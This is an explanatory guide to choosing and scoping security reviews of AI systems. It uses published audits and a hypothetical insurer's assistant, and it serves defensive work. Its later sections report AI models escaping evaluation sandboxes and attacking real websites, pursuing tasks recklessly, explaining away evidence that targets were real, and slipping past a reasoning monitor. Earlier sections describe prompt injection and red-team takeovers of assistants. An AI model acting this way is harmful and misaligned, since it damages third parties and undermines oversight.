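Trail of Bits had full access to the source code, the documentation and the running machines. It assumed the attacker was a Meta insider with physical access to the servers. It spent a sixth of the time on the design phase, which produced a description of the system and a threat model, and the rest looking for places where the real system fell short.

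Hess and colleagues count their findings by severity and by category, such as cryptography (11) or data validation (6), but not by the activity that led to them, which readers can only guess from the findings' titles. One finding was that Meta could identify users by changing an encryption key, which a reviewer could suspect from a diagram showing who hands out the keys. Another was that the processor's reported security version was not checked against its certificate, which a reviewer would normally discover by reading code. A third was that the host could take over a virtual machine through environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. Having a machine to test on helps confirm this kind of flaw. If firms recorded how they found each flaw, clients would have much better evidence for deciding which kind of review to buy.

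Trail of Bits also recommended an incident plan for every component and records of who had handled each processor, which are the kinds of controls a gap assessment covers. It listed these among its recommendations rather than its 28 findings, so a client who tracked only the findings could easily miss them.

Several findings in the two reports look alike. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group found that the host could give a virtual machine unnecessary network connections, and Trail of Bits found that it could expose unnecessary input and output ports. NCC Group also objected that Meta supplied the encryption key settings to the app, which resembles Trail of Bits' finding about changing keys. Both firms noted that the length of a message or reply can reveal something about its content. It would not be surprising if these findings overlapped more than those in the OpenMRS study, because both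 firms worked from the design and the source code, and Meta had given them much the same security goals.

NCC Group and Trail of Bits may have judged the seriousness of similar problems differently. NCC Group named a missing freshness check among its three most notable findings, because it would have let an attacker keep using an old virtual machine image with known flaws. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists an entry with a similar title, "Transparency artifacts do not expire", and rates it as informational. The entries may describe different parts of the problem, so this is weak evidence of a disagreement.

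Nobody appears to have counted the overlap between the two reports. heise online's *Writing Help* adds their totals to get 49 vulnerabilities, which counts any flaw that both firms reported twice. The total also includes Trail of Bits' 12 informational findings, which many people would not call vulnerabilities.

Summaries can also make repairs look more complete than they are. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The full report lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. Both can be true if the unresolved parts did not compromise the privacy model, but someone who read only the summary would probably assume that Meta had fixed every serious flaw the audit found.

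### Ordinary web flaws and prompt injections

Many of the flaws in AI products have nothing to do with a model. Hugging Face commissioned Trail of Bits to review version 5 of Gradio, its open-source library for building web pages where people can try out machine learning models. In four weeks of effort, Trail of Bits found 27 issues: 8 of high severity, 1 medium, 11 low, 6 informational and 1 undetermined. Three of the high-severity findings in Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) are kinds of flaw also found in other web software. Two are faulty checks on which other websites may send requests to a Gradio application, and the third lets an attacker make the server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing. According to Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5*, the company fixed all the issues before releasing version 5.

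In the Comet review, by contrast, Trail of Bits concentrated on the AI assistant and demonstrated four prompt injection techniques. None of the 28 finding titles in its WhatsApp report mentions prompt injection. The WhatsApp model summarises messages for the person who requested the summary, whereas Comet's assistant can open web pages and read e-mail, so their greatest risks differ. A review's findings depend heavily on which risks the client and reviewers choose to focus on. The WhatsApp report therefore does not show that prompt injection is rare, nor does the Comet article show that browsers have no other flaws.

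Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported an indirect prompt injection flaw in Comet a month after its launch, and so after Trail of Bits' pre-launch review (Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, *Agentic Browser Security*). According to Tom's Hardware, they hid an instruction in a Reddit post and could take over a user's Perplexity account when the user asked for a summary of the page.

The reviewers may have missed this route, Perplexity may have fixed only part of what they reported, or the product may have changed after the review. In any of these cases, users could not rely on the review, even though a competent firm had looked for prompt injections before launch.

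### What the published reports leave out

Companies publish few security reviews of their AI systems. NCC Group's *Reports*, a selection of the firm's public reports, has four entries for 2025. Two of them cover AI services, one from WhatsApp and the other Google's Private AI Compute. Both companies promise privacy in the names of these services, and a report from a respected firm supports that promise. A company has much less reason to publish an embarrassing report about an internal chatbot.

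Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The contracts are usually written for each assessment, and outsiders rarely see the terms. This makes it hard to tell whether reviewers skipped a component because they ran out of time or because the client did not want it examined.

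The timing of the WhatsApp report is a mild example. Trail of Bits delivered its draft on March 4, 2025, checked Meta's fixes in April and May, and delivered the final version on August 26. Fixing flaws before describing them in public is responsible, but it means readers see the service after months of attention. Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), which announced the Gradio review, is a joint post with the client and quotes the client's praise for the reviewers. Neither practice makes the findings wrong, but both are reasons to give the full report, including its list of exclusions, more weight than the announcement.

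Published reviews are probably also more thorough than most. The two WhatsApp reviews took about 60 and 115 working days, while the insurer's planned penetration test would take 20. A much shorter review is unlikely to produce a similar list of findings, even if the system has just as many flaws.

The severity labels are not comparable either. A later flaw in Gradio let a visitor to some applications obtain the server owner's Hugging Face access token. Tenable's *Gradio* (2026), a security company's advisory, rates it as high. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives it 5.9 out of 10, or medium. That score comes from CVSS, a common formula that combines judgements about how hard an attack is and how much damage it does. The database entry classes the attack as complex. Classing it as simple, with everything else the same, would raise the score to 7.5,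 or high. Because one judgement can change the label, adding up the "high" findings in reports from different firms is not very meaningful.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no published study appears to compare an architecture review, a gap assessment and a penetration test on the same AI system. The studies of threat modelling tested only design analysis, and Elder and colleagues compared ways of examining code and running software. The WhatsApp reviews combined design analysis, code reading and live testing, but neither firm set out to assess all of Meta's safeguards against a standard such as SP 800-53. A gap assessment probably finds different problems from a penetration test, but nobody has measured how much their findings differ.

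## Why a clean penetration test does not replace a control review

Without measurements of the overlap, the argument for buying more than one review depends on what each can detect. If an organisation buys only a penetration test and the testers find little, that result does not prove that its security controls work, even when the testers are good.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer gives its claims assistant a new tool that refunds overpaid premiums. The assistant also searches policy terms and customers' claim files. It uses a rented model that the supplier fine-tuned on sample letters the insurer bought from a data dealer. An employee must approve any refund above €200.

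Two testers spend ten days attacking the staging copy from an ordinary customer account. They fail to obtain an unauthorised refund or another customer's file. Their report lists one low-severity finding, an outdated library on the web server. The head of claims concludes that the approval rule works, that customers' files are safely separated, and that the security team has everything under control.

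### How much a clean result can show

A clean test is evidence for a control only if the testers would probably have found something without it. Suppose the insurer thinks beforehand that a particular weakness exists with probability *q*, and that the testers would report it with probability *d* if it did. If they never report weaknesses that don't exist, then after a clean report the probability that the weakness exists is

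*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

If the probability of a flaw before the test (*q*) is 50% and the test has an 80% chance of finding it (*d*), a clean report lowers the probability to 17%. If *d* is only 25%, the probability is still 43%. The most productive testers on the university network found about a quarter of the known flaws, although that network was far larger than the insurer's assistant. If *d* is zero, the probability stays at 50% after a clean report, however skilled the testers are.

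*d* varies by weakness. The insurer's testers had a fair chance of noticing a faulty login page and no chance of noticing that nobody reads the security alerts, but the head of claims has applied the same test result to both.

The insurer could estimate *d* by planting a few known weaknesses, say five, in the staging copy. If the testers find only one, their failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that none exist. Finding all five would be encouraging, but people tend to plant flaws that are easier to find than the ones they have overlooked.

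In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) evaluated Multics, an operating system that the US Air Force hoped to use for handling secret and top-secret material together. They wrote that a "tiger team" of expert attackers can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove there are none. They broke into Multics and still judged its design principles significantly better than those of other systems of the time, a comparison that a count of successful break-ins could not have supported.

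### Where the attack does not reach

Scarfone and colleagues point out that tests often have a narrow scope because time is short, while attackers can take as long as they need. Organisations also tend to avoid techniques that might disrupt their systems, which attackers are willing to use. Scarfone and colleagues conclude that an examination is more likely than a test to reveal weak policies and settings.

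For example, the insurer's firewall may have 300 rules, four of which allow traffic that the security policy forbids. An assessor who compares the rules with the policy can find all four. A penetration tester finds one only by sending the right traffic to the right address, and has little reason to look for the other three after getting through.

The result also applies only to the kind of attacker that the testers imitated. The insurer's testers used a customer account, so their test reveals little about what a claims handler could do. She has a staff login, knows which refunds nobody checks, and may be able to add documents to the search index. According to NIST's catalogue of controls, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a test can determine how well a system resists penetration within constraints such as time, resources and skills. The conclusion should state those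 constraints. The insurer can fairly say that two testers with a customer account failed to get an unauthorised refund from the staging copy in ten days.

According to NIST's 2014 manual, a penetration test records what specific assessors found at a specific point in time. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

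An advisory from the security publication SC Media lists testing only at deployment, and not after changes, as one of four failure patterns in AI security testing. In its example, a document search system has gained three document collections and two connections to outside services since it was tested six months earlier, and nobody has checked whether the access rules hold for the additions. SC Media recommends testing again whenever the configuration changes, not only when developers release new code. At the insurer, someone could add a folder of medical reports to the search index from a settings page, and a rule that required tests only for new code would not cover that change.

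A penetration test's findings also depend on the environment tested. *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), a guide from the US General Services Administration, has required tests in production since 2012 so that they reflect the risks of the system under review. In production, the insurer's testers could have found settings that exist only there. But if the training department runs an old copy of the assistant containing real claim files, neither a staging test nor a production test would cover that copy.

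A penetration test does not check the many controls that play no part in an attack, such as restoring backups, rehearsing the incident plan and cancelling a leaver's access. A control can also go untested because another one works. If the attachment filter stops every file that the testers upload, no hidden instruction reaches the model and nobody learns whether the refund tool would have paid. The insurer then finds out when someone gets a file past the filter. To test the refund tool before that happens, the insurer could switch the filter off in staging for two of the ten days.

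Even when testers break in, they leave most controls untested. According to Scarfone and colleagues, testers who work without the IT staff's knowledge normally get in through the most basic vulnerabilities. One way in is enough for their purpose, so they don't try all the others.

Some AI incidents do not involve the tested system. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Employees' use of unapproved AI tools caused 44% of confirmed AI incidents, a larger share than data poisoning or prompt injection. The percentage is rough, because only about one in five organisations had confirmed an incident and many could not say whether they had. Still, if a claims handler pastes a medical letter into a free chatbot, a penetration test of the insurer's own assistant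 would not reveal the leak.

NIST therefore treats a penetration test as a way for organisations to understand a system better, but "not as a means to verify the security and privacy features" it has, according to *800-53a*, a set of notes on the current manual (NIST, 2022). The manual's 2014 edition has nearly the same sentence and gives the complexity of modern information technology as the reason.

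Both texts also list validating existing controls, such as firewalls and intrusion detection, among the things an effective penetration test does, which seems to contradict this. The statements are consistent if the test validates only the controls that the testers encounter, as when a firewall stops one of their attacks. The notes also say that an assessor may carry out penetration testing of key components during a control review, so NIST treats it as one of the methods available in a review.

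### A refusal is not a block

At the insurer, the €200 refund limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt. The testers asked for larger refunds in 100 different ways, and the assistant refused every time. For an unauthorised refund to happen, the model has to request it and the refund tool has to carry it out. The model never made such a request, so the testers did not learn whether the tool would reject one.

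Suppose the model refuses 99% of such requests and the attempts are independent. By the earlier arithmetic, 100 attempts would have only a 63% chance of exposing a missing check in the tool. If all 100 fail, an insurer that initially thought the check was equally likely to be present or missing should still put the chance that it is missing at 27%. One forbidden request sent straight to the tool would show whether the check exists, because a tool without it would pay.

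SC Media describes this failure pattern as testing the model's behaviour instead of the system's enforcement. It recommends testing enforcement directly. Penetration testers can do this on the payment tool by sending forbidden requests from the assistant's service account, as if the model had cooperated, and checking that the system blocks them.

| Request to the refund tool | Correct result | What another result would mean |
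|---|---|---|
| €150 to the right customer | Paid | The tool is not working, so the blocked requests below prove nothing |
| €200.01 without approval | Blocked | The tool does not enforce the limit |
| €500 with a note reading "approved by manager" | Blocked | The tool trusts text that the model can write |
| €500 with a genuine approval for a different refund | Blocked | One approval works for any refund |
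| €500 with a valid approval, sent twice | Paid once | An attacker can reuse an approval |
| €500 with a valid approval, but a new bank account | Blocked | An attacker can redirect an approved refund |

The permitted request is as important as the forbidden ones. If the test account is empty, the tool will reject every request, and testers who send only forbidden ones will wrongly conclude that the limit works. Engineers can also switch the limit off in staging and resend the €200.01 request, which should now go through. If it still fails, something other than the limit stopped it the first time.

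Karger and Schell set three conditions for the part of a system that enforces access rules. It must be tamper-proof, every attempt to reach data must pass through it, and it must be small enough to be proved correct. A sentence in a system prompt meets none of these conditions. An attacker's text can make the model disregard it, the model may fail to follow it even without an attack, and nobody can prove how a large language model will respond to every input. A few lines of code in the refund tool could meet the first and third conditions.

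The second is harder to meet because money may leave by another route. For example, the assistant might be able to write notes in the claims database, and an accounting program might read those notes overnight and issue any refund marked as urgent. An attacker could then get a refund without using the refund tool, which would still pass all six tests in the table.

SC Media's commentary *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* describes seven case studies in which restricted coding agents broke their intended boundaries by interacting with trusted software outside the sandboxes meant to contain them. It also discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped containment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Those evaluations ran with reduced safeguards, so they were not typical of a company's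 assistant, but the commentary draws practical advice from them. Testers should follow an agent's output to every program that acts on it, and should check what the agent does when a tool fails or something blocks its task. At the insurer, that means putting the real model back after the direct tests, blocking a refund, and watching what it does next.

One failure pattern SC Media describes is testing the text that users type without testing whether the search returns only results they are allowed to see. Testers looking for leaks between customers therefore have to check what the search service returned as well as the model's answer.

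SC Media's *What AI Validation Actually Tests* says that the results of a search test are unreliable unless someone has already verified identities and access rights. If a former contractor's account still belongs to the claims team, the search service can apply its rules correctly and still give him every file the team can open. The article's scheme also has no separate test for monitoring. Even direct tests of enforcement therefore depend on someone checking who has left and whether anyone reads the alerts.

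The last failure pattern is that testers usually organise their report by type of attack, so an auditor may learn that the prompt injection tests went well but not whether anyone tested the search permissions. SC Media recommends one entry per control, with the test, the result and the evidence. If the insurer's report had contained the line "Refund limit: not tested, no request reached the tool", the head of claims could not have drawn his conclusion. SC Media gives no figures on how common the four patterns are, but a client can check its last report for them in an hour.

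### Ten weaknesses in one assistant

Suppose the refund limit is one of ten weaknesses in the insurer's hypothetical system. The table shows how likely each review would be to find each one. These ratings are judgements based on what the reviewers look at, because nobody has tested this experimentally. They are based on an architecture review of documents and interviews, a gap assessment with a broad baseline and access to production settings and records, and the ten-day penetration test in staging.

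| Weakness | Architecture review | Gap assessment | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service account can read every customer's file | Likely: the list of permissions shows it | Likely: baselines require least privilege | Possible: only if an attack gets as far as using the account, and staging has the same rights |
| Only the prompt sets the refund limit | Likely: reviewers ask which software enforces each limit | Possible: depends on whether the baseline requires a check outside the model | Possible: the model has to give in, or the testers have to call the tool directly |
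| The model obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded file | Likely as a route, but reviewers cannot say how often it works | Possible: assessors may accept a filter that exists but fails | Likely: testers try it and count the successes |
| The web server uses an outdated library | Possible: only if the component list gives versions | Likely: assessors compare installed versions with current ones | Likely: a scan often recognises the version |
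| Storage is open to the internet, but only in production | Unlikely: the diagram shows it as private | Likely: the exported settings show it | Unlikely: staging has the correct setting |
| A departed contractor's key still works | Unlikely: diagrams show connections, not who holds the keys | Likely: assessors compare keys with the list of leavers | Unlikely: the testers do not have the key |
| The system deletes logs after seven days | Possible: only if the design states the period | Likely: assessors compare the setting with the required period | Unlikely: attacks work the same with short or long logs |
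| Nobody is responsible for the alerts | Possible: only if reviewers ask where alerts go | Likely: assessors ask for a name and recent responses | Unlikely: testers rarely see what happens to an alert |
| Nobody verified the fine-tuning data | Likely if the diagram includes training | Likely: assessors ask where the data came from | Unlikely: a poisoned model can behave normally until it meets its trigger |
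| The supplier may change the model without notice | Possible: the diagram shows the supplier, but not the contract | Likely: assessors read the contract | Unlikely: testers see only the current model |

The gap assessment does well here partly because many of the ten weaknesses involve permissions, settings, records or contracts. It would do worse on ten coding errors. Its results also depend on the baseline, since an assessor working from a general list of IT controls might never ask about fine-tuning data.

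The contractor's key is a weakness that is hard to see from outside. An assessor can find it without attacking anything, by comparing the list of keys with the list of people who have left. NIST's 2014 manual covers reissuing shared credentials when someone leaves a group. A tester who found the key by luck would know that it opened the storage, but might assume that its owner still worked there.

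Both methods are limited in what they can find in the fine-tuning data. Someone could have planted letters in the dealer's collection to teach the model to approve any claim that mentions a certain repair shop. Testers who do not know the shop's name would have to guess it. SC Media's *AI application security explained* says that standard application security tools work on code and were not built to inspect training data. The gap assessor would find that nobody verified the letters, but would not identify the poisoned ones. The insurer would still have to decide whether to trace the letters' origin or retrain the model without them.

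Checking who is responsible for alerts is simple but easily forgotten. SC Media's *Where control exists in AI systems* recommends asking who is responsible for each point where a company can enforce a limit. The insurer could partly answer this from the penetration test it has already bought, by comparing the testers' log with the alerts the test set off and asking who opened each one. If the staff knew about the test, though, they were probably more attentive than usual.

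The testers measured only the model's refusal rate, and the supplier is free to change the model. Suppose an update lowers that rate from 99% to 95%. Without a check in the refund tool, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would then have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, up from 63%. The test report would be out of date from the day of the update, and nobody at the insurer would know.

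Some of these weaknesses are worse together. If the contractor uses his key to steal files in March, nobody reads the alerts, and a week later the logs of what he took are gone. When the files appear for sale in May, the insurer cannot tell whose they are or how they got out.

### The case for attacking the system

The insurer also needs the penetration test. Suppose a gap assessor checks three of the insurer's rules and finds that they all work as written: refunds go only to the bank account on file; customers can change that account after entering a code sent to their e-mail address; and the assistant may update an e-mail address on request, with the system logging each change.

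An attacker writes to the assistant in a customer's name and asks it to update the e-mail address. The code needed to change the bank account on file now goes to the attacker, who enters his own account and requests a refund of €190. That amount is below the limit for approval, so the customer loses the money even though every control worked.

A longer checklist would not solve this. Fifty controls form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and few assessors could consider them all. A tester told to get money out of the system can instead start from the refund and work backwards through whatever would let her redirect it. An architecture review might find the same chain, but only if the diagram includes the change of e-mail address.

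Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us* describes a more dramatic example, in which testers who do this work for clients attacked a consumer assistant using only its ordinary chat interface. They gained full control of the environment behind it, removed the safeguards written into its prompt, and turned it into a tool for attacking other users. By their account, the agent carried out most of the attack itself because it was configured to act autonomously and be resourceful. They do not name the product, so outsiders cannot check this. But an assessor who found those safeguards in the configuration file could easily have marked them as present.

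Cobalt's figures suggest that testing AI systems is worthwhile. About one in three findings from its tests of AI applications were high risk, compared with about one in eight for other systems. Cobalt has an interest in this conclusion, and its clients may not be typical. Help Net Security also reports that clients had resolved only 38.4% of the serious AI findings, partly because the fix often depends on a model supplier. Repairing what testers find is itself a control, and an assessor can check it by comparing earlier test reports with repair records.

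Brundage and colleagues warn that audits of the most advanced AI developers could degenerate into a checkbox exercise. They want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, which is closer to how a good attacker works than to following a fixed list. They also warn against "abstraction errors", where someone draws a wrong conclusion by treating one part of a system as the whole.

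This is a strong objection to checklists, which divide a system into small parts, but it applies equally to a penetration test of one environment. Brundage and colleagues consider isolated evaluations of models and systems insufficient, however rigorous, because risk also comes from computing hardware and from how a company governs itself. Their argument therefore supports active investigation as part of a broad review, but it does not support replacing the review with a test.

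A control review can also make a system look worse than it is. According to the notes on NIST's current manual, one failed control, or sometimes several, may not affect the protection the organisation needs. If the insurer keeps logs for 80 days and its baseline requires 90, the assessor has to report a gap, although few attackers would benefit from it. Scarfone and colleagues think testing can give a more accurate picture of security than examination. That is plausible for any weakness the testers reach, because they can show what an attacker would gain from it.

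### What each result can refute and support

A single counterexample can refute a general claim, so a successful attack is much stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. Similarly, in a control review, one former contractor's working key refutes the claim that the insurer cancels every leaver's access, while 25 cancelled keys only make the claim more likely.

| Result | Claim it can refute | Claim it can support |
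|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | "No customer can get a refund without approval" | An attacker can exploit this weakness, with about this much effort |
| Attacks through the normal interface fail | "Anyone could break in within an hour" | This environment resisted these testers, from this starting point, for this long |
| The tool blocks a forbidden request sent to it directly | "Only the prompt sets the limit" | The tool enforces the limit for requests of this kind |
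| An assessor finds a missing or faulty control | "We cancel every leaver's access" | A route may be open, whether or not anyone has used it |
| Settings and dated records show that a control worked | "Nobody ever reviews the accounts" | The control worked for the items and period that the assessor checked |
| A reviewer finds a flaw in the design | "Untrusted text cannot trigger a payment" | Every copy built to this design probably has the flaw |
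| A reviewer finds no flaw in the design | "The plan has no safeguard against this threat" | The planned controls would stop the threats considered, if engineers build them as drawn |

The head of claims held three beliefs, and each needs different evidence. He can test the approval rule by having someone send the refund tool one request for €200.01. To learn whether customers' files are separate, he needs the production settings, a list of everyone who still has access, and direct searches across accounts. His belief that the security team has everything under control is mostly about what people do from week to week, so he should ask for dated records of their work.

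## Choosing, ordering and contracting the reviews

Before asking for quotes, an organisation should write down what it wants to know. "Could a customer's e-mail ever set off a payment?" is a question about design and calls for an architecture review. "Would we notice a stolen key and cancel it?" is about safeguards, which a gap assessment checks. "Can a customer get money out of the assistant we launch in March?" is about one environment and calls for a penetration test.

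### Time, access and price

The insurer might plan its three reviews like this:

| What the insurer wants to know | Review | What the reviewers need | Insurer's staff time | Reviewers' time | Price at €1,200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the design sound? | Architecture review | Diagrams, system prompt, tool definitions, account permissions, interviews with engineers | 3 days | 5 days within two weeks | €6,000 |
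| Are the safeguards complete? | Gap assessment | Policies, exported settings, dated records, interviews in several departments | 10 days | 12 days over six weeks | €14,400 |
| Can someone break into this environment? | Penetration test | Test accounts, a staging copy, logs, a contact on duty | 5 days | 20 days over two weeks | €24,000, plus €1,000 for use of the model |

The day counts and the daily rate are assumptions for one small system, not market averages. Published reviews vary widely in effort. 7ASecurity's lightweight threat model took 1.35 working days, and NCC Group's review of WhatsApp's AI service took 115 person-days.

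A price is hard to judge without knowing how many days it covers. Pen Test Partners' *G-Cloud 15 Lot 3 Cloud Support* (2026), a British security firm's offer to UK public bodies, describes a typical arrangement. The firm multiplies the days needed by a day rate, and its proposal states the duration, the cost and the grade of consultant. A buyer comparing two quotes should ask for all three, because €12,000 might buy eight days of a senior tester or fifteen of a junior one. The buyer should also ask whether the price includes a retest. Pen Test Partners lists secure design and gap analysis as consultancy, separately from penetration testing, so a buyer who wants all three reviews may be dealing with different teams within one firm.

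Pen Test Partners promises its report within five working days of finishing the test. If the insurer allows ten working days for the test, five for the report, ten for repairs and three for a retest, the test has to start 28 working days, or nearly six weeks, before launch.

Accreditation is only a partial guide to choosing a firm. NCSC checks the technical competence of firms in its CHECK scheme, but it has not assessed their ability to analyse specialist technologies such as industrial control systems, and it tells buyers to verify any claim to such expertise themselves. The same caution makes sense for AI, so the insurer could ask each bidder for a redacted report on an AI system and check whether its prompt injection findings give the number of attempts. A firm that carries out a CHECK test also has to send its report to NCSC, unless the system is classified as secret or higher.

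### Design first, then controls, then attack

It usually makes sense to do the architecture review first, then the gap assessment, then the penetration test, because each review produces material for the next. The architecture review gives the gap assessor an up-to-date list of components and accounts, and the penetration testers can use documents from both earlier reviews. Nobody appears to have measured whether this order finds more flaws, so the case for it is that it saves work.

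Suppose a design review has a probability *p* of leading to a redesign, after which the testers would have to repeat *r* days of work. Doing the design review before testing then saves *p* × *r* days of testing on average. If *p* is 40% and *r* is ten days, the saving is four days, or €4,800 at the insurer's rate.

Testing first can still be worthwhile. If the insurer's assistant has had access to customers' files for a year and nobody has ever tested it, two days of testing may reveal a vulnerability that should be fixed without waiting for the architecture review. A quick demonstration can also help when managers refuse to pay for repairs because they consider the danger theoretical. After a break-in, the insurer should start with a review of its controls, since it first needs to know which keys still work and what the logs recorded. If it is buying a finished product whose supplier won't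 disclose the design, it may have to rely on a penetration test and a careful reading of the contract.

A small organisation that can afford only one review should usually buy a short architecture review and ask the reviewers to spend the last half-day sending forbidden requests to each tool. This costs a few thousand euros and covers the most damaging possibility, that an outsider's text can trigger a harmful action. The organisation can do the most valuable part of a gap assessment itself by checking its accounts and keys against its current staff list and finding out who receives security alerts. It should add a penetration test before the assistant handles many customers' private data or can act without approval.

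This advice doesn't suit a ten-person firm that uses an off-the-shelf chatbot with nothing connected to it. There is hardly any design to review, so the firm should spend its time on login settings, what staff may paste into the chatbot, and how long the supplier keeps that data.

### What the scope statement has to settle

NIST's six elements of a penetration test's scope apply to AI systems too, but they leave out much that can change from one week to the next. The insurer could add these entries and use them, with small changes, for all three reviews:

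| Item | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and settings, with a promise from the supplier to give notice of any change during the review |
| Prompts | A dated copy of the system prompt and of the descriptions that tell the model how to use each tool |
| Tools and data | Every tool with its account's rights, and every collection in the search index |
| Environment | Staging, with exported settings and a list of differences from production |
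| Suppliers | Written permission from the model supplier and the cloud host, with any limits they set |
| Exclusions | The training pipeline and the accounting program, each with a reason and the date of its last check |
| Logs | Prompts, outputs and tool calls kept for a year; reviewers delete their copies of customers' data after 30 days |
| Validity | The changes that make each conclusion lapse, and an end date |

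The model entry prevents a problem that ordinary software rarely has. If the supplier replaces the model on the fourth day of a ten-day test, the testers end up with results for two systems and too few attempts on either. The contract should specify whether the testers start again and who pays for the lost days.

Suppliers often attach conditions when they permit testing. The model supplier may allow hostile prompts but forbid attempts to overload its service or reach other customers' data. The testers then can't tell whether the supplier keeps each customer's data separate, and the report should list this as untested. The insurer has to rely on the supplier's own audit reports for that part.

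Exclusions need reasons because readers of a report tend to forget what was excluded. From the entry "Accounting program: excluded, too old to test safely", the board can tell that nobody has checked a route by which money can leave the organisation. If the entry is only "accounting program: out of scope", a reader may assume that someone else has looked at it.

### Changes that call for a retest

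Pen Test Partners recommends testing web applications at least once a year and after major changes to the code. For an AI system, changes to the model, prompts, tools and data are also reasons to retest. Retesting everything after each change would be unaffordable, but most changes undermine only some of the earlier results.

| Change | What is no longer reliable | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The measured success rates of prompt injections | The injection tests, but not the direct tests of the tools |
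| Someone rewrites the system prompt | The same rates, and any restriction set only in the prompt | Injection tests aimed at the changed part |
| The assistant gets a new tool, or an account gets more rights | The conclusion about how much harm an injection could do | A short design review of every path to and from the tool, then direct requests to it |
| A new collection joins the search index | The separation between users | Searches from several accounts |
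| The insurer changes its cloud host | The checks of settings, access and logs | Those parts of the gap assessment, and a scan |
| An incident occurs | Every conclusion that it contradicts | The tests of the control that failed, then of others like it |

The insurer saves money here if its restrictions are in ordinary code. When the refund tool itself enforces the €200 limit, a new model can't remove that limit, so the earlier test of it still counts.

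Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically make a deep assessment of what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor what changes quickly, such as the system's settings. The insurer could do a modest version of this monitoring with a nightly program that compares the model version, prompt, tool list and account rights with the scope statement and e-mails the security team when they differ.

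### When the test environment is not what it seems

The scope statement describes what both sides believe the test environment to be. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and their testers discovered that some of their environments had been quite different from what they had believed.

AI developers measure their models' hacking skills by having them attack simulated companies. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a search of 141,006 such runs. In six of them, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in total. The models were working in environments built by Irregular, the firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

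In one case, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. The models could not reach the simulated target, so they found and attacked the real website instead. They obtained passwords and access to a database of real records. The attacks in all three cases were basic, exploiting faults such as weak passwords. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the attack.

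OpenAI used the same firm and had a similar experience. According to OpenAI (2026), a model that was told it had no internet access exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company, but in this case missed a little-known domain. A single check would not be enough anyway, because someone can register the name later. Irregular now wants to recheck its environments before every run.

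It is still unclear how far the fault spread. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic reports that its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that Irregular has not given a total count. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

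Such incidents are hard to find by watching a few trial runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so if runs were independent, 1,000 trial runs would have a 96% chance of showing no incident. But someone who tried to open an outside website from the test machine would have found the open connection within a minute. As with the refund tool, testing the barrier directly is far more informative than waiting for a model to encounter it.

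The test environment cannot always be sealed, because real attackers use the internet and a realistic test may need it. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access for a test that began on July 25. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover what they were allowed to do on the open internet. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. A list of forbidden systems can never be complete, so the scope should state that anything not listed as a target is off limits.

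Testers also can't count on an AI agent to stop by itself. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it now thinks the models pursued their task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. One model did stop when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same transcript.

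Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Before every evaluation, they should confirm that the environment is sealed, and they should keep access keys outside it. The prompt should state the permitted targets and actions, and should phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open. A model told "You do not have internet access" may instead conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the simulation. Testers should also check that the task can be solved, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. A monitor that has been given the scope should end any run that violates it.

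Monitoring a connection is weaker protection than closing it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

The insurer's staging copy could cause harm in much the same way, even with human testers. The twenty invented customers need e-mail addresses, and if an engineer makes these up, some may belong to real people, who would then receive letters about claims they never made. Addresses ending in ".example" or ".test" avoid this because those endings are reserved and nobody can register them. Before the first attack, the testers should try to reach an outside website, the production database and the real payment service from staging. All three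 attempts should fail, because the only outside connection the assistant needs is to the model supplier.

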